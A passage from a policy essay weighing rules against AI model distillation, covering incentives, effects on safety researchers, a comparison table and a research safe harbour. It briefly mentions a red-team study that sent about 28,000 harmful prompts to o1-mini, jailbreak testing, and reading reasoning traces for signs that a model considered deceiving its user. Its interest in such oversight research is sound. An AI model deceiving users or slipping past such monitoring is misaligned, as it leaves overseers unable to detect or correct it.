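If a rule stopped all copying, the company in the example above would gain $60 million whether or not it did any safety work. It could spend the money on safety or on a larger model. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include its deals for $500 billion in computing power, which suggests that extra revenue might go toward more computing power.

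Sen and colleagues find that if a regulator can detect distillation reliably enough, some finite penalty will deter it completely. The established company can then charge monopoly prices because its cheaper rival has gone. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies also warned in their open letter that premature restrictions on open-weight AI could stifle competition, according to eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*.

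Arrow also argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces sales the monopolist was already making. The same could be true of safety, since a protected company whose customers have nowhere else to go gains little by offering them a safer model.

On the other hand, competition can encourage companies to rush. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 paper in which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. Protecting a few large companies might therefore reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it might also reduce the commercial reward for being safer than a rival. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers or regulators demand safety.

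### What defences cost outside researchers

Safety researchers often need the same access to models as distillers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, for example, sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts and trained other models on the replies. A good distillation detector should flag this kind of experiment, and terms that forbid training other models on the answers could prohibit it. Without such experiments, outsiders would have to rely on a company's own claims about whether its safeguards survive distillation.

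A researcher who wants to know whether a model considered deceiving its user can learn more from the full reasoning trace than from the provider's summary, so hiding the trace makes this research harder. Withholding token probabilities also makes it harder to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

Editing the traces could be worse than hiding them, because the reader may not know that anything is missing. If a provider used the method Li and colleagues propose, a researcher looking for signs of bad reasoning would be studying a version of the trace written afterwards.

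Account checks also affect honest users, and a researcher who sends thousands of jailbreak prompts is more likely than most to trigger a false alarm. Anthropic's ban on sales in China shuts out Chinese safety researchers as well as the developers the company accuses of distillation.

As a partial solution, Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, so they could read a model's full reasoning without exposing it to distillers. But this would do little for university researchers who aren't selected as evaluators.

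### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Protection for the owner's revenue | Who must do safety work | Effect on researchers and honest users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties for fraud only | Partial; honest customers may still train rival models | Nobody | Small, if they use their own names |
| Ban on competitive distillation | Greatest, where governments can enforce it | Nobody | May deter research that trains models on answers |
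| Licensed distillation with safety conditions | A fee from each licensed copier | Licensed copiers | Depends on the licence |
| Duties on whoever releases a model | Indirect; copiers can no longer save money by skipping safety | Every developer the regulator can reach | Heavy for small developers unless the rule exempts them |
| Safe harbour for research | None | Nobody, but outsiders find failures more easily | Protects researchers from bans and lawsuits |

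Sokhansanj favours penalties for fraud only. In the worked example, each month of delay to the copy is worth $6 million to the owner, so enforcement would have to delay the copy by a little over four months to cover the cost of the safety work. The delay might be shorter if copiers bought transcripts or opened accounts honestly.

The proposals closest to a ban come from IAPS and Benjamin Jensen, who want Congress to class some distillation as trade secret theft or as a crime. Just Security favours sanctions but concedes that they would burden American companies, and suggests reducing the disruption with licences and time to wind down existing dealings.

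Even a well-enforced ban on copying would protect a model only temporarily. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, others can usually reproduce it more cheaply as hardware and algorithms improve, so more of them find it worth acquiring. A government that wanted owners to spend the extra time on safety could limit protection to models whose owners met a safety standard.

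Nobody prominent seems to advocate licensed distillation as a way to improve safety, though IAPS notes that AI companies already offer authorised distillation. An owner could require customers to test a student model's refusals before releasing it, and could withdraw access from those that didn't. But the owner in the worked example would lose $60 million to a direct rival, so it would charge at least that much for a licence, and the rival might not expect to earn it back. Voluntary licences would therefore go mostly to customers that don't compete with the owner, such as hospitals.

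Using human writing and art as training data raises a similar problem. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) finds that free use leaves creators unpaid, but that strong property rights also give them too little incentive to create. If the same is true of AI outputs, stronger rights for model owners wouldn't be enough to set a good price for licensed distillation.

Anthropic supports duties on all frontier developers, whatever the origin of their models. In its scaling policy, it favours having third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough, while trying to spare smaller companies. In November Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and independent tests, with regulators able to block training or release. Because regulators would test the finished model, they wouldn't have to prove that it was distilled or settle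 whether a student model picks up its teacher's refusals.

Such duties could also favour large companies. A $25 million safety requirement would add a quarter to the cost of a $100 million original but make a $10 million copy three and a half times as expensive. The duties also do little about a foreign developer that publishes weights online, although a regulator could still set conditions for companies that host the model in its country.

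A safe harbour for research would stop providers from banning or suing people who tested models in good faith. Maldonado has similarly called for the House bill to protect legitimate research. A distiller might pose as a researcher, so the protection would need conditions, such as working under one's real name, telling the provider in advance and keeping any student model off the market. A limit on volume would also help. A cap of 100,000 exchanges would have allowed the o1-mini study, which used 28,000 prompts, but not even the smallest campaign that Anthropic reported in February.
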